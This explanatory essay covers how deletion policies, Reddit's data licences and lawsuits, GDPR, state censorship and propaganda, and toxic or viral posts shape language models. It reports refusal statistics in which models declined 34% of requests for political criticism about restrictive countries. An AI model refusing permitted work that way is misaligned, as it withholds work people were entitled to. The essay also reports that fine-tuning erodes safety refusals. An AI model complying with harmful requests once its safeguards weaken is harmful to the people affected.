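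If the woman deletes her post, the feed sends out a short record with the post's identification number and the action "deleted". The record can also include her username, the subreddit and the time. The customer's software looks up the number in its own copy of Reddit, and the customer must erase the post within 24 hours, including from test systems. If she edits the post instead, the action is "updated", and the customer receives the old wording a second time, along with the new wording that must replace it. When a post disappears and Reddit's system gives no reason, the action is "gone", and the customer must treat it as a deletion.

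In the 2019 feed, moderators' removals have their own action, "banned", and customers must erase those posts as well. It is less certain whether the Compliance API passes on moderators' removals to AI licensees. Accounts of it by PPC Land and LexBlog, both based on Reddit's court filings, mention only deletions by users. Reddit's announcement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*, requires partners to respect users' deletions and "any content we remove for violating our Content Policy". That policy is site-wide, and the announcement doesn't cover posts that volunteer moderators remove for breaking a forum's own rules, such as a ban on medical advice. Those removals probably do reach AI licensees, since Reddit had already built a feed that carried them, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

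If they do, a licensee learns much more about removals than a developer working from a crawl, but not enough to judge them. The sample "banned" notice has no field for the rule that the post broke, so spam and a disallowed question about side effects look the same. The guide also doesn't describe any notice for a post that a moderator restores, so if a forum reverses a mistaken removal, the customer's copy might never recover the post.

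X also sends developers notices, in near real time, when users delete or edit posts or make them private, according to X's documentation.

These feeds matter because people delete many of their posts. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that users had deleted roughly half of their submissions to three large advice subreddits, mostly within the first day or week. A scraper that copied those forums every hour and never checked back would hold many posts that users had since deleted. Pushshift, the archive behind much of the research on Reddit, had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* (Reagle) lists this among Reddit's stated reasons for cutting off Pushshift's access.

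### Deletion after training

A post is easy to erase from a dataset, but once a model has trained on it, any effect it had is spread across the model's parameters. The technology blog Pixel Envy pointed out that nobody will retrain a model each time somebody deletes a comment, and objected to any suggestion that deleted posts cannot end up in AI.

The notice's effect therefore depends on when it arrives. If it arrives before training, the developer can leave the post out. If it arrives afterwards, the current model does not change, but the developer can keep the post out of the next one by building that model's corpus from the updated copy. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that the text no longer influences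 the model.

Since a single post rarely affects a model's answers, the delay matters most when the model can repeat the post word for word. The 2019 rule covered "all copies of Reddit data" in a customer's systems, but it is unclear whether such a model counts as a copy. A licence for AI training would have to state explicitly that it does.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco in June 2025, making five claims under state law and none for copyright infringement. It accused the company of breaking the user agreement, profiting unjustly from the posts, burdening Reddit's servers (a claim called trespass to chattels), interfering with Reddit's contracts with its users, and competing unfairly.

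Reddit alleges that Anthropic trained Claude on posts scraped between December 2021 and October 2024. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been blocking its crawler from Reddit since mid-May. Reddit says its server logs show more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the months that followed. PPC Land notes that ClaudeBot had no verification protocol, so impostors using its name could account for some of those visits. *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Allegedly Scraping Content to Train Claude AI* reports that the complaint also cites Claude's statement that it had learned from some Reddit data but did not know whether users had since deleted any of it. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot cannot look up its own training data. Reddit wants damages, a share of profits, and an order withdrawing technology built on its content, which could include Claude.

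Anthropic denies the claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) reported that the company also called the case a "quintessential" copyright dispute, and argued that Reddit had framed it as something else because it doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. The distinction matters because federal copyright law displaces state claims that protect the same rights. Under copyright law, Anthropic could also argue fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books but is not a defence to breach of contract.

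Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, and Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. She agreed that Reddit's posts are the kind of work copyright covers, but held that every claim contained an element beyond copyright. The contract claim, for instance, concerns how visitors may access the site, and the interference claim concerns Reddit's privacy promises to its users. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) goes through all five claims.

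The judge was deciding only which court should hear the case, and her statements rest on Reddit's allegations, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. This applies even to the parts of her order that read like a verdict, such as her statement that she "finds" Anthropic bound by the user agreement. Anthropic's lawyer told her that the contract was "an allegation of a bargain", but he accepted at the hearing that the agreement allows bots to visit the site but not to scrape it. When Rijo wrote in September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the parties could compare Reddit's logs with Anthropic's crawling records, but no court has yet ruled on such a comparison.

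### The ruling on SerpApi and Perplexity

A developer that cannot get posts from Reddit may find parts of them in Google's search results. In October 2025 Reddit sued three companies that help customers collect those results (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) and Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine". Reddit alleges that the first three companies got past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots, and took almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. It also alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

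Perplexity allegedly fed the snippets to a model as it answered questions, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model does not have to learn the text in training. Deletion can work here because a snippet erased from the database is no longer available for the next answer. But Perplexity has to be told about the deletion, which Reddit's contracts are supposed to ensure.

On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so he made no finding on whether either company did what Reddit says. He held that SearchGuard can count as an access control under the DMCA even though anyone can read the same results in a browser. He compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents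 and stays shut for other visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). A robots.txt file does not block access, which helps explain why OpenAI won on the access-control question in the Ziff Davis case.

SerpApi had argued that Reddit could not show harm without naming users who had left because of the scraping. Reddit answered in its *Plaintiff’s Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that scraping makes it impossible to keep its promises about deleted posts. The judge accepted damage to Reddit's reputation as a plausible injury and gave particular weight to the deletion feature, which he thought helps people speak candidly about subjects such as mental health, fertility and addiction. The woman with the antidepressant is the sort of person he had in mind, but the injury he recognised is Reddit's, and she is not a party to the case.

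Reddit's licence also helped its case, because it set specific restrictions on use and required Google to protect the content. Less than two weeks earlier, another judge had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi because Google had said only that it held licences. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies with well-documented licences will be better placed to sue scrapers.

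Judge Engelmayer did dismiss Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. He held that copyright law displaced them, and that bypassing a technical barrier did not make them different enough from copyright claims to survive. Four months earlier in California, Judge Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about unjust enrichment. A platform's control over text it doesn't own may therefore depend on where it sues.

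The judge has since let the main circumvention claim against Oxylabs proceed, and SerpApi filed counterclaims in August. He has paused discovery on one of these, an antitrust claim, until he decides whether to dismiss it, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

### The European duty to pass on a deletion

European law has provided for something like a deletion notice since the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The current rule, Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires an organisation that corrects, erases or restricts the use of someone's personal data under that law to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to. A Reddit post written under a pseudonym can still be personal data if someone could work out who wrote it.

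| | Reddit's deletion terms | GDPR Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | A user's deletion; in the 2019 feed, also edits and moderators' removals | Correction, erasure or restriction of personal data under the GDPR |
| Who receives it | Companies with a licence | Every recipient of the data |
| Exceptions | Whatever the contract allows | If notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort |
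| Can the person ask who received the data? | The terms give no such right | Yes |
| Who can enforce it | Reddit | Regulators and courts, including on the person's complaint |

Article 19 gives the author more power than the contract does, but it covers fewer of a moderator's decisions. If a moderator removes the woman's post because the forum forbids medical advice, the removal is not normally an erasure under the GDPR, so no duty to notify arises. The duty might arise if the post revealed someone else's home address and the platform had no lawful basis for keeping it.

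Deletion-notice rules are harder to apply to crawlers, because a platform doesn't hand them data as it does a licensee. Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, an organisation that has to erase personal data it made public must take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies removed. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in *Proximus* (2022), where a man had asked a Belgian telephone company to remove his number from its directories. The court held that a regulator could order the company to inform search engines too. A platform could notify the operators of crawlers it recognises in its logs, but it could not trace every dataset made from their copies.

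The GDPR doesn't fully settle what happens to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that regulators need to assess case by case whether a model contains personal data. Where developers have processed data unlawfully, regulators may in some cases order them to erase the dataset or even the model.

### What contracts achieve, and for whom

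A licence gives the platform knowledge and control that it would not have over a crawl. Reddit knows which companies train on its users' writing, can require them to erase posts, and can take them to court if they don't. This is real accountability, but only between two companies. Reddit's users cannot enforce the licence, although Reddit is selling their posts. People who use the resulting model have no say in the licence. They cannot find out from it what moderators removed, and the training data summaries that the EU requires need not name every website.

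The contracts also do little about bad moderation. The terms Reddit describes in its court filings concern access, permitted use, privacy and retention. They require a licensee to delete its copy of a deleted post, whether or not the decision to delete it was sensible. If a forum wrongly removes every post about a side effect, a licensee that complies will erase them all too.

Critics see the lawsuits as an attempt to restrict access to public conversation. In a 2026 SerpApi press release, the company's founder, Julien Khaleghy, objects that Reddit is charging for what people posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith". According to MLex's *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case* (2026), SerpApi's counterclaims accuse Reddit of shutting out every search engine except Google since July 2024, against users' wishes. SerpApi sells scraping tools, so it has an interest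 in the outcome, but The IPKat, an intellectual property blog, also argues that Google's parallel suit protects Google's dominance in search. The danger is greatest for university groups and small companies that cannot pay Reddit $60 million a year. Researchers have already lost Pushshift as a source of fresh data. If only the largest developers can obtain recent posts, fewer outsiders will be able to check what models learn from them.

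Reddit's strongest reply is that deletion doesn't work if anyone can copy posts, and Reagle's figures suggest that this affects a great many people. But Reddit could protect privacy without charging for it, by offering free deletion notices to anyone who holds a copy of its posts, including Common Crawl and academic archives. Notices in the 2019 feed can name the author and link to the post, so a public version could give snoops a list of what people had just decided to hide. Reddit could reduce that risk by leaving out names and links and giving notices only to registered archives that agree to act on them. This would still require some contract, but it wouldn't have to cost millions.

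## What censorship and state media do to models

Deletion notices can't help when a platform rejects text before publishing it, as Baidu Baike does. Comparing Baidu Baike with Wikipedia gave researchers early evidence that control over publishing can change how AI systems behave. Later studies have tested commercial chatbots and dozens of languages. Nearly all of this research concerns governments, which control much more of what people write than a forum does, so an ordinary platform's decisions probably have smaller effects.

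### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

Baidu Baike reviews edits in advance and requires editors to register under their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders and the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that the site automatically returned an error when they tried to create entries on the June Fourth Movement (the 1989 Tiananmen protests) and the activist Wu'erkaixi.

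Chinese-language Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and allows anonymous editing, but the Chinese government blocked it intermittently from its early years and has blocked all of it since May 2015. The site lost about 3 million page views a day because of the 2015 block, according to research that Yang and Roberts cite. After a block in 2005, even editors outside China contributed less, because they had lost many of their readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike, which is censored, had 16 million entries and was 16 times larger than Chinese-language Wikipedia. A developer who wanted a lot of Chinese text therefore had a practical reason to choose Baidu Baike.

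Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on each encyclopedia. A word embedding is a list of numbers (300 in this case) that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow, the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word such as "democracy", the researchers calculated:

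score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

They used synonyms of "stability" and "prosperity" as the positive words and synonyms of "chaos" and "decline" as the negative ones, because Chinese propaganda uses these ideas to contrast Communist Party rule with Western democracy. They divided the difference between the two encyclopedias' scores by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Words about democracy scored 0.50 lower in the Baidu Baike embeddings, and words about the Party scored 1.05 higher. With a general list of positive and negative words, the differences were 0.56 and 1.39.

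Some results didn't fit this pattern. Words about freedom scored 0.62 lower with the propaganda list but about the same with the general one. With the general list, the names of dissidents and other people the Party denounces scored higher in Baidu Baike. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to acquire clear associations. Of the 18 people they checked, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Removing text about someone may leave an AI system with little information about them rather than a hostile view.

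To see whether these differences mattered in practice, the researchers trained programs to classify Chinese news headlines as positive or negative. All the programs learned from the same hand-labelled headlines, but some used embeddings from Baidu Baike and others used embeddings from Wikipedia. The best type of program was about equally accurate with either source, scoring 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to notice that the two versions made different mistakes. The Baidu Baike versions rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about people the Party admires more positively. One of the Baidu Baike versions labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative.

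Because only the embeddings varied, they must have caused the programs' different mistakes. Censorship's share of the difference between the encyclopedias is less certain, because their editors may also hold different opinions, and censorship affects who volunteers to edit and what they know. Nobody can therefore reconstruct the text Baidu Baike would contain if it had never censored anything, so Yang and Roberts used Chinese Wikipedia as the closest available substitute.

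### Scripted news in a training corpus

Governments also add text. China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, sends newspapers scripts to print. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed this text from the web into models in six linked studies. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to official scripts, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

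They first searched for this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked a sample, and each judged that at least 85% of pairs involved copying, even among those just above the threshold. The search found more than 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of about 189 million documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

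Blocking state media websites would remove only a small part of this text. About 12% of the matching documents came from identifiable government or news sites. The ten domains with the most matches include a machinery manufacturer's website and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think most matches come from stock official phrases that have spread across the Chinese web, and a smaller share from reprinted articles.

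In the team's best-known comparison, CulturaX contains about 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This overstates the difference because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of the same text in five of the companies' models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of the state material, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models were trained on official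 language, but it doesn't show how much of it was in the training data or which websites it came from.

### Training a model on scripted news

The clearest causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or random CulturaX documents that matched neither. They then gave every version the same training in following instructions and asked each one 144 questions about China. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text.

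After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. The original model and the model trained on 64,000 random documents both answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

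The effect was strongest when the researchers asked in Chinese. It was weaker in Japanese, which shares some tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer. There was some effect in English too. This suggested that commercial models whose training data is secret could be tested by asking them the same question in two languages.

The 6,400 articles might affect commercial models much less. Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to outweigh them, and they came near the end of its training, when text tends to have more influence. The 80% figure also measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Still, the experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers further than ordinary state-controlled news about similar events.

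### The same question in two languages

To test a commercial model, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each had come from. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. This makes it unlikely that the model is more positive about everything in Chinese.

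The team then used AI judges to test more models on 828 questions about six countries. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

Questions from real users produced the same pattern. The researchers took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 similar questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. But in about half of those, users asked for new text, often for school or work, so a slanted answer could reach people who never used the chatbot.

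The last of the six studies covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, according to Reporters Without Borders' index, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, they showed little difference or a slight tendency the other way. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much of their language is online. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models were not just more positive about all governments in those languages.

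*Nature* took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by then the companies had essentially retired the models in it, so the team repeated some of the tests on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to the project's *Model Audit* page, every model still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The relationship with press freedom also persisted, according to its *Cross-National Audit* page. The new tests used a panel of AI judges for most models and left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. That exclusion matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that refused 33.6% of the questions in the cross-national test, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

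DeepSeek's results also show that comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that is equally strong in both. On questions about China, its Chinese answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than its English answer only 59% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. But *Model Audit* explains that DeepSeek's English answers were already strongly favourable. In a direct comparison between models, it was the most favourable in both languages.

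### Simplified and Traditional characters

Comparing Chinese with English also means comparing two very different languages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided this by asking the same Chinese questions in both Simplified and Traditional characters. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A model represents the two scripts with different tokens, so it can associate each with different training text.

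The researchers gave seven American models the prompt "Tell me about X", repeating each prompt ten times. The topics included 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained, and, as a control, 491 neutral nouns. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in Traditional characters described detention camps and genocide.

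The team compared how often the models refused, how opinionated their answers were, and how closely the subjects' names were associated with positive or negative adjectives. It also trained a classifier called CensorshipDetector to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. On news articles, the classifier correctly separated Chinese state media from the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition 91% of the time. Those outlets also differ in style and subject matter, so the classifier may be detecting those differences as well as censorship.

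The researchers report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but the detailed results are mixed. The table uses their figures for prompts in Chinese. A difference on sensitive subjects is more convincing if the same model shows none on neutral nouns.

| Measure | Models with a significant difference on sensitive subjects | Of these, models with no significant difference on neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|
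| Refusals, in either direction | 6 of 7 | 5 |
| Less opinionated answers in Simplified | 4 of 7 | 2 |
| More answers classed as censored in Simplified | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| Weaker links to opinionated adjectives in Simplified | 3 of 7 | 1 |

Censorship is a hard way to explain the refusals. Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence, but in total the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified ones (7,850). CensorshipDetector also classed a substantial share of the two Claude models' Traditional answers as censored but almost none of their Simplified ones, which is the opposite of the expected result. The paper adds to the evidence that the script of a question can change a model's answer about Chinese politics. It provides weaker evidence that censored training text is the reason, and the researchers say they can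 make only limited causal claims.

### Other explanations

People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without censorship. The Llama experiment partly addresses this, since scripted news had a larger effect than random Chinese web pages. But the random pages also made answers more favourable, so the gap between languages in commercial models probably reflects both state scripts and ordinary opinion. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, and censorship has influenced ordinary opinion too.

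Developers' decisions are another possible cause. After pretraining, they train models how to answer and what to refuse, and they may do this less thoroughly in Chinese. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models on 145 political questions and found that refusal rates depended more on whether a model came from China than on the language of the question. China regulates its developers directly, including by requiring them to test each data source, so web data alone cannot explain a Chinese model's answers.

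American models can also follow restrictive speech norms without having learned them from censored text. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, asked ten models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In one refusal, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. A model could learn that from an accurate article about Chinese law and then apply its developer's general instruction to be cautious. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, which suggests developers can avoid this problem.

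The team excluded refusals from the newer *Nature* tests, so refusals can't explain the language gap. Other kinds of training after pretraining, or the way a company filters its Chinese text, still could. To separate these causes, a developer would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the state material, or use data attribution methods to estimate its effect. Waight and colleagues couldn't do this with commercial models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they acknowledge that no single study proves their claim, but argue that the six studies together make a convincing case. That seems right for the general claim that state media affects models, but the size of the effect in any commercial model remains unknown.

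### How far this applies to private platforms

A private platform's decisions could affect a model in the same way, because removing text changes the training data regardless of who removes it or why. The *Nature* team also looked at 41 vaccination schedules used in more than 59 countries, and the results suggest that public health agencies can influence models' answers too. The team had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, so an institution may influence them without intending to.

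But the Llama experiment added text, while moderators mostly remove it. Removal can still give the remaining text a larger share of the total. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages on a subject contain official wording, about the highest rate in CulturaX. If someone deleted half of the other 76, the official share would rise to 24 of 62, or 39%, without any new propaganda. Similarly, if a health forum deletes patients' accounts of a drug's side effects, a larger share of the remaining text on the subject will come from the manufacturer's leaflet. None of these experiments tested how strongly models respond to such a change.

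Publishers' decisions about access can have a similar effect. FDD (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, found that chatbots searching the web often send users to state media because it is free, while many Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers. This finding is about the sources chatbots cite, but the same blocks also keep recent journalism out of training data.

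Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Reddit has plenty of text, but its users write in their own words, mostly in English, and many other sites cover the same subjects. Its moderators' decisions should therefore affect models much less than Chinese state media does, except on subjects that people discuss almost nowhere else. Baidu Baike fits these conditions better, even though a private company runs it, because it is very large and its rules on sources encourage editors to repeat official wording.

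## What toxic and attention-seeking posts do to models

Most moderators deal with insults, spam and clickbait, and rarely with state propaganda. Ranking software determines which of the remaining posts reach a large audience. Models learn from the posts that stay up, so stricter moderation could affect their quality. Since 2025, several groups have tested parts of this idea by training models on text with more or less of the material that moderators remove, and the cleaner text has not always produced the better model.

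The researchers varied the data mix themselves in all of these experiments. None of them varied a real platform's moderation policy, which would require comparing a model trained on the platform's actual text with one trained on the text it would have had under different rules. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how moderation affects a model, though they do show how certain kinds of text affect it.

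### Popular posts on X

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether popular posts on X harm models. They sorted a public collection of posts from 2021 to 2023, once by engagement and once by quality. For engagement, they counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and compared these with posts of more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For quality, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini pick out superficial or sensational posts, such as conspiracy theories and clickbait. Its labels agreed with those of graduate students 76% of the time.

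The researchers then continued pretraining four finished models, of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on either the junk or the comparison posts. The engagement test used only about 1.2 million tokens of each. Afterwards, they gave every model the same short training in following instructions.

The popular short posts did the most damage. After training on them, Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 57.2% of a set of hard school science questions correctly, compared with 72.1% after training on the long, ignored posts. On a test of finding information in long texts, it scored 71 instead of 89.7. Sorting posts by quality produced a smaller gap on the science questions (67.7% against 76.6%), which disappeared once better posts made up a fifth of the mix. In most of its wrong answers, the model gave a conclusion without reasoning first.

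Post length was only part of the cause, although short posts could plausibly teach a model to give short answers. Selecting posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points on science questions, compared with 10 points when selecting by length alone. Length mattered more than popularity for safety. On a 100-point scale for following harmful instructions, short posts raised the score by 28.6 points and popular posts raised it by 6.4.

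The results from Xing and colleagues raise doubts about treating popularity as a sign of quality, as OpenAI did when it collected web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. But OpenAI took the pages, not the posts, and Dolma dropped Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters, so neither rule would have selected the short viral posts used in that study.

Such posts probably affect models less in an ordinary corpus, where they are mixed with much other text, than they did in this experiment. Here the models trained only on X posts at the end, and even the long, ignored posts lowered Llama's science score from 77.2%. In the quality test, the model's score for willingness to follow harmful instructions rose from 61.4 to 84.4 with junk posts and 83.8 with comparison posts, so low quality can't explain the increase. Xing and colleagues call their work a pilot study and do not settle whether other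 platforms' posts have similar effects.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that whether abusive text makes a model worse depends on what the developer does after pretraining. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They kept the amount of C4 text constant at about 20 billion tokens and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion, until it made up as much as 25% of the total.

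Training on more 4chan text generally made the base model (the model after pretraining) more toxic. But models trained on some 4chan text responded better to correction. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, from 0 to 100, when they continued passages from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups.

| Correction applied | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
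|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxic text, and pushing the model away from it as it writes. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measured a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

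entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Each *v* is an arrow of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept's arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added examples of it. If the same happens with toxicity, a model trained on plenty of toxic text can represent toxicity more separately, and a developer can then suppress it with less damage to everything else. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal numbers of the model trained with 4chan text, which supports this explanation.

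The benefit has limits. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, an effect that was small with weak steering. Adding 4chan text improved the results of further training on example answers, a very common method, by less than two points. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again. If a developer releases the base model without correcting it, the 4chan text only makes the model more abusive.

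The scores come from Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater that is now being retired. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited automated moderation systems on reclaimed slurs and found that none reliably agreed with the judgment of the communities those slurs target. Toxicity scores like these may therefore count some friendly speech as abuse.

The Dolma team had found that a harsh toxicity filter generally produced better models, which seems to conflict with this result. One difference is that Li and colleagues added abusive text to a fixed amount of clean text. In a corpus of fixed total size, every abusive page displaces another page, so the trade-off of including abuse may be less favourable.

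### Training only on the safest text

A very strict platform might remove all abuse before it reaches the developer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then compared two models of 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on all the pages and the other only on pages that scored 0.

Maini and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that each model complied with. Teaching the models to refuse such requests brought this share close to zero. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless further training can weaken refusals. After that, the model trained on all the pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. The researchers think the second model did worse because its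 training pages contained no harmful text, so it had not learned how to respond to such text.

Explaining harmful text worked better than deleting it. The team had another model rewrite moderately harmful pages with added context, which reduced compliance to 33.6%. For example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Turning the worst pages into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request lowered compliance to 25.1%, and adding short texts about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20%.

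Some of the same researchers varied the timing in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Each model saw only safe text until the researchers added the rewritten pages and refusals, which they did at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was again the least safe, and the models that received the other material after 20% or 60% were the safest. When the researchers used a method that steers the model away from flagged content as it writes, adding the material from the beginning worked best. This supports the earlier finding, but it isn't an independent replication, since the group reused its own datasets and model design.

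If the result carries over to forums, a thread in which members rebut a dangerous claim could be more useful to a model than the same thread with the claim deleted. Nobody has tested this, and the explanations in these experiments were much clearer and more polite than most forum arguments.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

Deleting text does work when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a specialist list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

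The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about this kind of biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models were still resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred.

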